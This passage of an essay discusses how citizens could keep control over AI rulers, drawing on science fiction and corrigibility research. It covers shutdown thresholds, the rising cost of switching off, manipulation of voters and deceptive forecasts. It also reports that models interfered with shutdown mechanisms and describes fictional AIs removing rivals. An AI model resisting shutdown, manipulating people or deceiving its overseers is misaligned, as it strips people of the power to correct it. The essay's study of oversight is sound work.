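One of the 107 precautions is that the AI will die if ninety per cent of the human species ask it to. When Stephen asks, the figure is about 89.8 per cent, and a moment later the AI disappears.

This works perfectly as a switch. The AI counts the requests honestly, tells people the total and goes without a struggle. But Stephen is still on Mars, and his wife is so far away that he can't reach her for decades. The AI tells him to be glad that it did not last longer, which is a fair description of what the rule achieved. Revocation can stop a ruler from doing anything more, but it can't undo what the ruler has already done, so it protects people less the faster a ruler can act.

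The rule also counted requests that people had made, though the AI could predict what they would ask. If Yudkowsky's programmer had told it to stop when it expected ninety per cent to object, Stephen would have woken up at home. But people would then have depended on the AI to report predictions that counted against it.

A ninety per cent threshold has an obvious purpose. It prevents a bare majority from switching off a system that the rest need, perhaps in a panic that would have passed by the weekend. But it also means that just over a tenth of the people can keep a ruler that everybody else wants gone. If a share d of the people will never ask for its removal, and the rule requires a share q to ask, removal is possible only if

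d ≤ 1 − q

With q at 0.9, the AI can't be switched off once more than one person in ten defers to it completely. Yudkowsky's AI had offended nearly everybody at once and would not lie or alter minds to win them back. Celest-A.I. could easily have kept one person in ten on its side, and could probably have kept enough people to avoid being switched off under a majority rule too.

### The man who switched off Multivac

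In Asimov's "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975), a giant computer runs the world and looks after its people, some of whom think of themselves as its slaves. Ronald Bakst wins the computer's confidence, so his companions take him for a collaborator, but he is looking for a way to disable it. He succeeds and tells the others that they are free. They look at him in silence, and he asks, less confidently, whether this wasn't what they wanted.

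Asimov ends the story there. The silence of Bakst's companions might mean that they never wanted freedom, or only that they are working out how they will be fed. People who complain about a ruler they can't remove don't have to consider how they would live without it, so their complaints are weak evidence of how they would vote if they could remove it. The companions had no reason to work out what they wanted until Bakst had acted.

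Bakst's act was also not revocation, since nobody else agreed to it. One man with access to the machine decided the future of everyone who depended on it, much as the machine had. A society that wants an off switch has to prevent any one person from using it alone, but a rule strict enough to stop Bakst may also stop a majority with good reasons.

Asimov had described the opposite case seventeen years earlier in "All the Troubles of the World", where Multivac wants to die and its guards stop it.

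### What switching off costs

Suppose the river town discovers a fault in its AI. The fault costs the town £3 million a year, compared with doing the same work without it, and the town expects to live with the system for another twenty years. Switching it off is worthwhile if

d · T > S

where d is the yearly harm, T is the number of years, and S is the one-off cost of switching off, which includes whatever goes wrong while people learn to manage again. Tolerating the fault will cost £60 million. At the beginning, while the planning office is still open, S might be £4 million. As the engineers retire and other institutions come to rely on the system, S rises. If it grows by 15 per cent a year, it changes as follows.

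| Years since the town adopted the system | Cost of switching off | Yearly harm at which switching off becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £4 million | £0.2 million |
| 10 | £16 million | £0.8 million |
| 20 | £65 million | £3.3 million |
| 30 | £265 million | £13.2 million |

The council should switch the system off if it finds the fault in the tenth year, but put up with the same fault if it finds it in the twentieth. The figures are invented, but the result depends only on the cost of switching off continuing to grow while the fault goes unnoticed. Some faults take a long time to notice. A badly sited basin, for example, may take thirty years to silt up.

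The last column also shows how much harm the AI can do to the town before the council has a good reason to get rid of it. In the thirtieth year, the AI could do £13 million of harm every year and the council would still be right to keep it. The council has the same legal power to remove the AI as it had at the start, but the AI would now have to do about sixty-six times as much harm to justify using that power.

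If the councillors only suspect the fault, switching off stops being worthwhile even sooner. If they think there is one chance in ten that the system has it, the expected harm over twenty years is £6 million, and switching off is worthwhile only in the first three years. That is hardly enough time for the system to build up a record that would justify the suspicion. The case for switching off is weaker still if the councillors count the benefits the town would lose if they were wrong.

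Hanna's studio faced both situations. TV Tropes reports that she had made an AI called Loki for another game before she made Celest-A.I. When Loki showed signs of wanting to take over the world, the staff shut it down and lost at most a game. Celest-A.I. later deletes the copies of Hanna's research that it can find online. It also approaches the programmers who could use that research and persuades as many as possible to move into the game. It says that a badly made rival could kill everybody, which is a good reason, and it does destroy at least one rival that was planning a plague. But those programmers were also the people most likely to be able to replace Celest-A.I.

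It matters most whether the town can replace the system or only abolish it. A modern city would also collapse without electricity, but nobody thinks the power grid rules it. The city can dismiss the company that runs the grid and keep the lights on, just as dismissing a government leaves the courts and hospitals open. If another system could take over the next morning, S would stay low for as long as that was true. In *Look to Windward*, having a replacement available protects the Orbital when its Hub Mind dies, though its people only exchange one Mind for another.

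A threat that would be ruinous to carry out can still restrain a ruler, as nuclear weapons are supposed to restrain governments. This works when the ruler is unsure what the other side will do, but an AI that predicted people well would know whether the council was bluffing.

### An AI that accepts correction

So far the AI has not resisted being switched off. AI researchers call the property of accepting shutdown *corrigibility*. Rost takes the term from a 2015 paper of that name by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. They call an AI corrigible if it co-operates when people try to correct it, change its goals or shut it down, even though its goals give it reasons to resist. It should also not deceive or manipulate the people in charge of it, should repair its safeguards or report that they are broken, and should pass these properties on to any system it builds.

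An AI doesn't need a fear of death to have a reason to resist. Suppose the AI that runs the flood gates values a dry year at 10 and has no other goal. If the council switches it off and the town floods, it gets 0, so it would rather nobody reached the switch. Soares and his colleagues examined an idea of Armstrong's that removes this incentive by giving the AI credit for being switched off:

credit for being switched off = what it would expect to achieve if left running

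If the credit were 8, the AI would still prefer to stay on. If it were 12, it would prefer to be switched off and might misbehave to bring this about. At exactly 10 it has no preference, but then it also has no reason to keep the switch working, so the method doesn't meet the paper's other conditions. The paper presents the problem as unsolved.

It is still an open question whether a system capable enough to resist correction can be made to accept it, according to Rost, who warns that the research is moving fast. He reports that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger systems. Methods for looking inside large models now work on commercial ones, but they pick out individual features and don't explain decisions. In experiments that Palisade Research published in 2025, several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not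 to. Researchers disagree about why, and some attribute much of it to confusing instructions. None of the models was running anything that people depended on.

Rost adds two institutional requirements. Identifiable people must have the authority to override the AI, and using that authority must not demand abilities greater than theirs. A council that needs the AI's help to understand whether it should switch the AI off fails the second requirement, even if the AI is fully obedient. He also cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to grow, which applies to the people who can switch the AI off.

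Corrigibility would remove only one of the obstacles to revocation. The town would bear the £265 million cost in the table even if the AI did not resist. Yudkowsky's AI obeyed its shutdown rule exactly. Celest-A.I. was forbidden to coerce anyone, and the corresponding danger in a shutdown vote is an AI that talks to every voter beforehand and then accepts the result without protest. Soares and his colleagues ruled out manipulation in their definition of corrigibility for this reason, and that may be the hardest part to specify, since an adviser that honestly explains what people would lose by switching it off is also influencing the vote.

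### Does a ruler that permits its own removal still rule?

Thomas Hobbes considered a human version of this question in *De Cive* (1642), where a people elects a monarch for a limited time. He thought the people remained sovereign if they had arranged to meet again on a fixed day and at a fixed place, without needing the monarch's permission. He compared them to a king who sleeps while a minister governs for him. If they could meet only when the monarch summoned them, the monarch was sovereign, whatever they had intended.

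On this account, an AI that governs the river town until the next vote is a minister if the town can hold the vote without it. Between votes, the AI rules over which gates to open and where to build, but the people decide whether the arrangement continues, much as they do with an elected mayor. The town has renewed the AI's role at every vote for forty years, but this does not count against its being a minister, as long as the voters would have ended the role for a good enough reason.

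Hobbes could assume that his sleeping king would be able to govern when he woke up. People who have left everything to an AI for forty years may be unable to govern themselves, and the AI's willingness to step down would then help them very little. Hume's passenger, who woke on a ship at sea, would gain little from a captain who offered the wheel to anyone who asked, if nobody else on board knew how to sail.

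An AI that wanted its people to be able to remove it would have to agree to go and also leave them enough of the work to stay good at it, including work it could do better and more safely itself. For example, it would have to let people run the flood gates on some nights when the river is high.

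## What would keep citizens in charge

Seven conditions might together keep citizens in charge when an AI advises them. One is letting people run the flood gates on some nights. Each condition addresses a failure in the stories, but each also has a drawback, usually the loss of some of the benefit that made people want the adviser.

### Citizens choose the ends

On Susan Calvin's account, Asimov's Machines went from working out how to reach people's goals to choosing the goals themselves. One remedy is to keep the two jobs separate, much as the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2012) proposes for citizens and human experts in *Deliberative Systems*. He thinks citizens are "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims. These are the things they value for their own sake, the limits they put on what the state may do, and how much of one good they would give up for another.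 Legislators, officials and scientists then work out how to achieve those aims.

Christiano gives citizens the job of choosing society's aims because people learn what they value in ordinary life. Some people think about those aims better than others, but *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (Christiano, 2019) argues that a society with many outlooks has no uncontroversial way to say who those people are. Christiano also answers the complaint that voters are ignorant. In surveys, between 30 and 60 per cent of people get basic political questions wrong, yet groups that gain the right to vote tend to get policies that serve them. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that southern American states cut schooling and other services for black and poor white people after taking away their votes. The states restored much of the money soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

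The river town's council could vote that no home should flood more than once a century, that the work may cost at most £30 million, and that it would give up ten hectares of farmland to protect one more street. The AI would then look for plans that fit those decisions.

But means and ends can't always be separated. Lem's Black Box planned to put a chemical in the drinking water to achieve an aim that everybody shared, a decent standard of living. People can also choose an end and be wrong about what it requires. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, repeats the philosopher Emma Bullock's example of a Muslim patient who refuses a drip because he wrongly believes it would break his fast.

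Citizens can stay in charge when a council sets the aims and an AI plans how to meet them, if some choices return to the council. When the AI finds several plans that serve the aims about equally well but harm different people, it would have to let the council choose. The council could also revise its aims after seeing what they led to. It would need to decide for itself how close counts as "about equally well", because otherwise the AI could avoid returning any choice by finding one plan slightly better.

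Ivanković objects that Christiano's citizens mostly choose among packages of aims assembled by others. People choose differently when the same options are worded differently, so whoever presents the packages can steer the choice. An AI that wrote the ballot would be extremely good at this. The town could check for this effect by describing the plans to half its voters in terms of homes protected and to the other half in terms of homes lost. If the two halves vote very differently, the result mostly reflects the wording, and the town should discuss the plans further before voting again.

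### Anyone can raise a question

Whoever controls the list of options can often choose the winner. The smelter town could therefore let any 200 of its 8,000 voters put a question on the ballot, even one about a plan the AI never considered. The AI would have to estimate the cost of that plan as carefully as it does for its own.

Under this rule, voters would soon face more ballots than they have time for. If one in a billion of the Culture's thirty trillion people called a ballot each year, there would be 30,000 ballots a year, or about 82 a day. Most would be local, but somebody would still have to sort them, and whoever did would control the agenda.

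A jury drawn by lot, with new members each month, could choose which petitions go to a vote. The rest would stay on public view so that people could see what the jury had passed over. An AI could group duplicate petitions, provided that it published its rule for doing so. Revel and Pénigaud want the designers of systems that summarise public opinion to make such choices explicit, so that people can question and revise them. The jury would sometimes choose badly, but no member would serve long enough to steer the town.

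### Reasons that somebody can check

Byerley asked a Machine for an explanation and got none, so he had to rely on one expert's guess. Christiano now calls his model incomplete for a similar reason. Citizens who set the aims also need reasonable confidence that society is pursuing them, and he doesn't think they can get that confidence without some knowledge of the facts.

Citizens can stay in charge without following the experts' reasoning. In his 2012 chapter, Christiano describes chains of *overlapping understanding*. An economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who knows less economics but more politics. The analyst explains it to a politician or a journalist, who explains it to voters. Neighbours in the chain share enough knowledge to check each other. Some content is lost at each step, and non-experts most often lose what they need most, the information that would let them tell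 a good theory from a rival one. Christiano adds three other safeguards. Experts who share a group's aims have a reason to serve it, experts from opposing parties look for each other's mistakes, and experts who get things badly wrong lose their reputations or their jobs.

With a far more capable AI, the chain has no one at the top, because nobody understands enough of the AI's reasoning to pass it on. The river town could require a written case for every recommendation, which the town's engineer could test against records the AI doesn't keep. A panel of residents drawn by lot would appoint the engineer, question her and report to everyone else.

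The rest of the town could end up deferring to the panel. Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* criticises proposals of this kind, along with epistocracy, as shortcuts that threaten citizens' own control, according to Equality by Lot's *Lafont* (2020). What happens after a panel reports also matters. Citizens' assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario each proposed a new electoral system, which then won 58 per cent of the public vote in British Columbia and 37 per cent in Ontario. In the opening chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, Mansbridge and colleagues note that British Columbia's newspapers covered the idea of an assembly more favourably than Ontario's and gave more space to how it worked. They also call it a mistake that neither government arranged for the wider public to discuss the proposals. Press coverage may not explain the whole gap, since the provinces can differ in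 other ways. But a town that wants residents to judge a panel's findings should pay for public meetings as well as for the panel.

A harder objection is that an AI limited to reasons people can follow loses its advantage. It keeps the advantage wherever people can check its answer, as with the bus timetable. Where they can't, the town can estimate what it loses. Suppose the AI claims that a plan nobody can check would save £10 million, while the best plan the engineer can check would save £7 million. If the uncheckable plan would save nothing when the claim is wrong, the council does better with the checkable one unless it is more than 70 per cent confident in the AI. If the AI is right 99 times in 100, insisting on the check costs the town nearly £3 million on average. The council may reasonably pay that to know what it is doing, but the same choice would be hard to defend if the plans were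 for a hospital and the difference was in lives.

### Advisers who can disagree

Asimov's four Machines could not check one another. To avoid this, a town could hire several AI advisers from different makers, give them different data, and have each submit its answer before seeing the others'. It could also pay them extra for finding faults in one another's plans.

Christiano thinks social science goes wrong when one class pays for it, and that a democracy improves it because unions, businesses and campaigners all support researchers who ask different questions. This suggests that the farmers upstream, the shopkeepers and the smelter workers could each have their own adviser, instructed to look for what the others have missed. These advisers would have a reason to disagree, which advisers that merely come from different companies may lack.

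If two brilliant advisers then disagree, Ruth can't tell which is right and may simply believe the better talker. But an adviser can point to the step where its rival assumed that the river never freezes. Checking that step is much easier than finding it, just as a good chess move is much easier to recognise when somebody points it out than to find. This works for mistakes that come down to one checkable step. When a disagreement has no such step, Christiano would let politicians choose any theory that a substantial number of experts accept, even if the politicians can't defend their choice over the others. The choice would then be partly arbitrary, but politicians would still make it.

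### No deceiving, and no correcting for dissent

In Asimov's story, a steel director always cut the Machine's production figure by a tenth, so the Machine raised his figure in advance to cancel the cut. To prevent this, an AI adviser could give its best estimate to an auditor before advising anyone, then give everyone that same figure. The director would get 100 and make 90, and everyone could see that he had caused the shortage. Asimov's Machines would not have accepted this safeguard, because they preferred to avoid the shortage.

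An adviser that corrects for people's mistakes can save lives. Suppose that the houses on one street flood when the river reaches 1.5 metres, but the people there have learned to ignore any forecast below 2. An adviser that expects 1.6 metres has a good reason to announce 2.1. But it could also forecast 1.6 and tell them that their floors are at 1.5. Some people will still stay, and some of them may drown when a lie would have made them leave. The lie would work until people noticed that the river never rose as high as forecast, and then they would ignore the higher forecasts too.

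An adviser whose figures are honest could still manipulate people with true statements, as Celest-A.I. does. The council could have opponents of each recommendation write half of every leaflet about it, with help from a rival adviser. Both sides could still influence voters, as in any election campaign.

### Some matters stay with people

The engineers who could have replaced the town's AI retired because nobody needed them. To prevent this, the town could keep some work for people even where the AI would do it better. People might decide jury trials, run the primary school, and operate the flood gates on a few nights each winter, when the AI could warn the crew but not take over. Residents would have to choose the tasks themselves, because an AI would probably offer them those where their mistakes would do the least harm, such as running the Culture's cable cars.

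One reason for this condition is that self-government has value apart from its results. Rost sees this value in the principle of subsidiarity, which serves self-determination as well as efficiency and so can favour local government even when a higher level would get better results.

The other reason is practice. Christiano, following the economist Anthony Downs, observes that people learn about public affairs largely as a by-product of their work, so a tax lawyer knows about taxes. He expects workers who have a say in running their firms to participate more effectively in politics too, but treats this as a hypothesis for social scientists to test. In a utopia where machines do the work, people would lose this education along with their jobs and would have to get it from deciding reserved matters.

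Citizens' mistakes while practicing can harm other people, however. If a crew misjudges the river, a family that never agreed to the risk loses its ground floor. Hospitals already accept a similar risk. An experienced surgeon would do most operations better than a trainee, but if only the best surgeons operated, there would be nobody to replace them in thirty years. So hospitals give trainees the simpler cases first and supervise them. A town could likewise reserve for its citizens work where mistakes are repairable, and use public funds to compensate anyone harmed. Some risk of death would remain, so the town should see an estimate of it before voting on which work to reserve.

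### The mandate runs out

Rost reports that some legal theorists treat a government as a trustee, which need not have been chosen by the people it serves as long as the arrangement remains revocable. But revocation requires somebody to organise a majority against a system that most people have got used to. If the AI's mandate instead lapses every four years, the question is sure to come up, and the AI's supporters have to organise. With a 60 per cent threshold for renewal, people who always defer to the AI can't renew its mandate alone until they make up 60 per cent of voters, whereas just over a tenth could have kept the AI of "Failed Utopia #4-2" in power.

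After forty years of good forecasts, the vote to renew the AI's mandate may take five minutes. No council will let the mandate lapse if that would cut off the electricity, so the vote becomes a formality however it is worded.

The town could prevent this by regularly taking some of the work back from the AI. Suppose that the AI does eight kinds of work, from flood planning to bus timetables, and is worth £1 million a year to the town in each. People or a rival system take over a different kind every six months, so each is handed over once every four years. This costs the town about £1 million a year, or £30 million over thirty years. That would be cheap if it prevented most of the rise in the cost of switching off, which reached £265 million by the thirtieth year in the earlier example. The rotation would also let voters compare the AI with an alternative, which they can't do if its service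 is never interrupted. The AI might do better every time, but voters would at least have seen both before deciding whether to renew it.

### Five fictional societies

| | Asimov's Machines | The Culture | Multivac's election | Williamson's humanoids | Simmons's Hegemony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens choose the ends | Unmet | Unclear | Unmet | Unmet | Unclear |
| Anyone can raise a question | Unclear | Met | Unmet | Unmet | Unclear |
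| Reasons that somebody can check | Unmet | Unclear | Unmet | Met | Unmet |
| Advisers who can disagree | Unmet | Unclear | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| No deceiving or correcting for dissent | Unmet | Unmet | Unclear | Unmet | Unmet |
| Some matters stay with people | Unmet | Unclear | Unclear | Unmet | Unclear |
| Mandate lapses unless renewed | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |

The marks for Asimov's Machines assume that Calvin's guess about them is correct. If she is wrong, several of the marks become unclear. In "Franchise", Multivac keeps its role after the president's term ends.

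The two conditions marked as met do people little good. Checking reasons is useful only to people who can act on what they find. The humanoids tell everyone their rule and apply it consistently, and Underhill understands their reasons perfectly but can do nothing about them. The Culture's citizens couldn't call a ballot on the plan for the Chelgrians because it was secret, so the right to raise a question depends on the rule against deception.

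No society in the table gives its AI a mandate that expires unless voters renew it. This has more to do with storytelling than with how hard such a rule would be to run, since a machine government that voters can let expire makes a story less alarming or a utopia less restful.

### People who argue with their systems

Ruthanna Emrys's *A Half-Built Garden* (2022) comes much closer to meeting the conditions. In 2083, networks of people who live along the same river system govern much of the Earth alongside shrunken national governments and exiled corporations. Pluralistic's review, *A Half-Built Garden* (2022), describes how these networks decide. Anyone can open a thread on a message board, where people argue and then vote. Algorithms that answer to the users keep the volume of posts manageable, and some machines post on behalf of rivers, trees and soil. These machines have to make their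 case in the thread like everyone else, and people can outvote them.

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2022), in *The democratic theory of "A Half-Built Garden"*, admires how the novel's algorithms work against people's biases, including their reluctance to admit they were wrong. He also describes how aliens who land there gain a right to see the data and a duty to help limit the damage once their ship's emissions reach the river. The Culture, by contrast, gave the Chelgrians no such standing.

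An algorithm that counters people's reluctance to change their minds in a way corrects for dissent. Unlike the Machines, the networks do this openly, and their members accept it as a rule of debate. Much still depends on who sets the weights. One of Farrell's readers, partway through the book, remarked that it shows the finished system from a lay person's point of view and explains little about how people designed it.

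The networks sacrifice speed and comfort. After a century of hard work, the planet is still recovering, and its climate is violent and unpredictable. Emrys, in *My Favorite Bit*, writes that the networks were never designed for first contact, and a reader quoted in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* notes that the system becomes unstable and untrustworthy during the crisis. The aliens, kind guardians of a sort, have come to save humanity by moving everyone off the planet, by force if necessary, but the networks would rather stay and do the work. The novel makes self-government easier in one respect, because its machines moderate and plead but don't seem far wiser than the people. It doesn't show whether a thread could stay in charge when faced with a Mind.

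Karl Schroeder's *Lady of Mazes* (2005) has machines of that kind. In the Archipelago, a group of posthuman worlds, powerful AIs called anecliptics keep what Schroeder's own summary calls a "sterile peace and order". According to Bewildering Stories, "votes" there are beings, combined personalities that form by themselves to look after a group's interests, so people have representation without having to decide anything. Software narratives steer each person towards suitable friends, careers and causes. According to the review *Schroeder, Karl -- Lady of Mazes*, there is even a narrative for people who dislike being steered, in which their struggle against the system succeeds as far as they can tell, which puts them in much the same position as Asimov's steel director.

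The heroine, Livia Kodaly, comes from Teven, a ring-shaped world that controls its machines differently. *Tech locks* there restrict technology and virtual reality to separate shared realities, each with its own way of life. In *The Tech Locks*, Schroeder quotes a character's explanation: "You tell it the way of life you want to have", and the lock shuts out technologies that conflict with that way of life. People choose how to live and the locks work out which tools would undermine that choice, which is another form of Christiano's division of labour. The character admits that it is hard to tell what a new tool will bring with it, so people in Teven have to trust the locks to judge this.

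In return, they give up any technology that would change how they live, and they share less of a world with their neighbours. Reactor notes that someone standing beside you may see you as a tree. Choosing a way of life also doesn't prepare them to live without the system. Strange Horizons recounts that after a local crash most of the survivors died or lost hope, because they could not grasp that a storm was just a storm and that no food meant no food. Livia and her friend Aaron did learn this, and they are the ones who set out to find help when invaders come.
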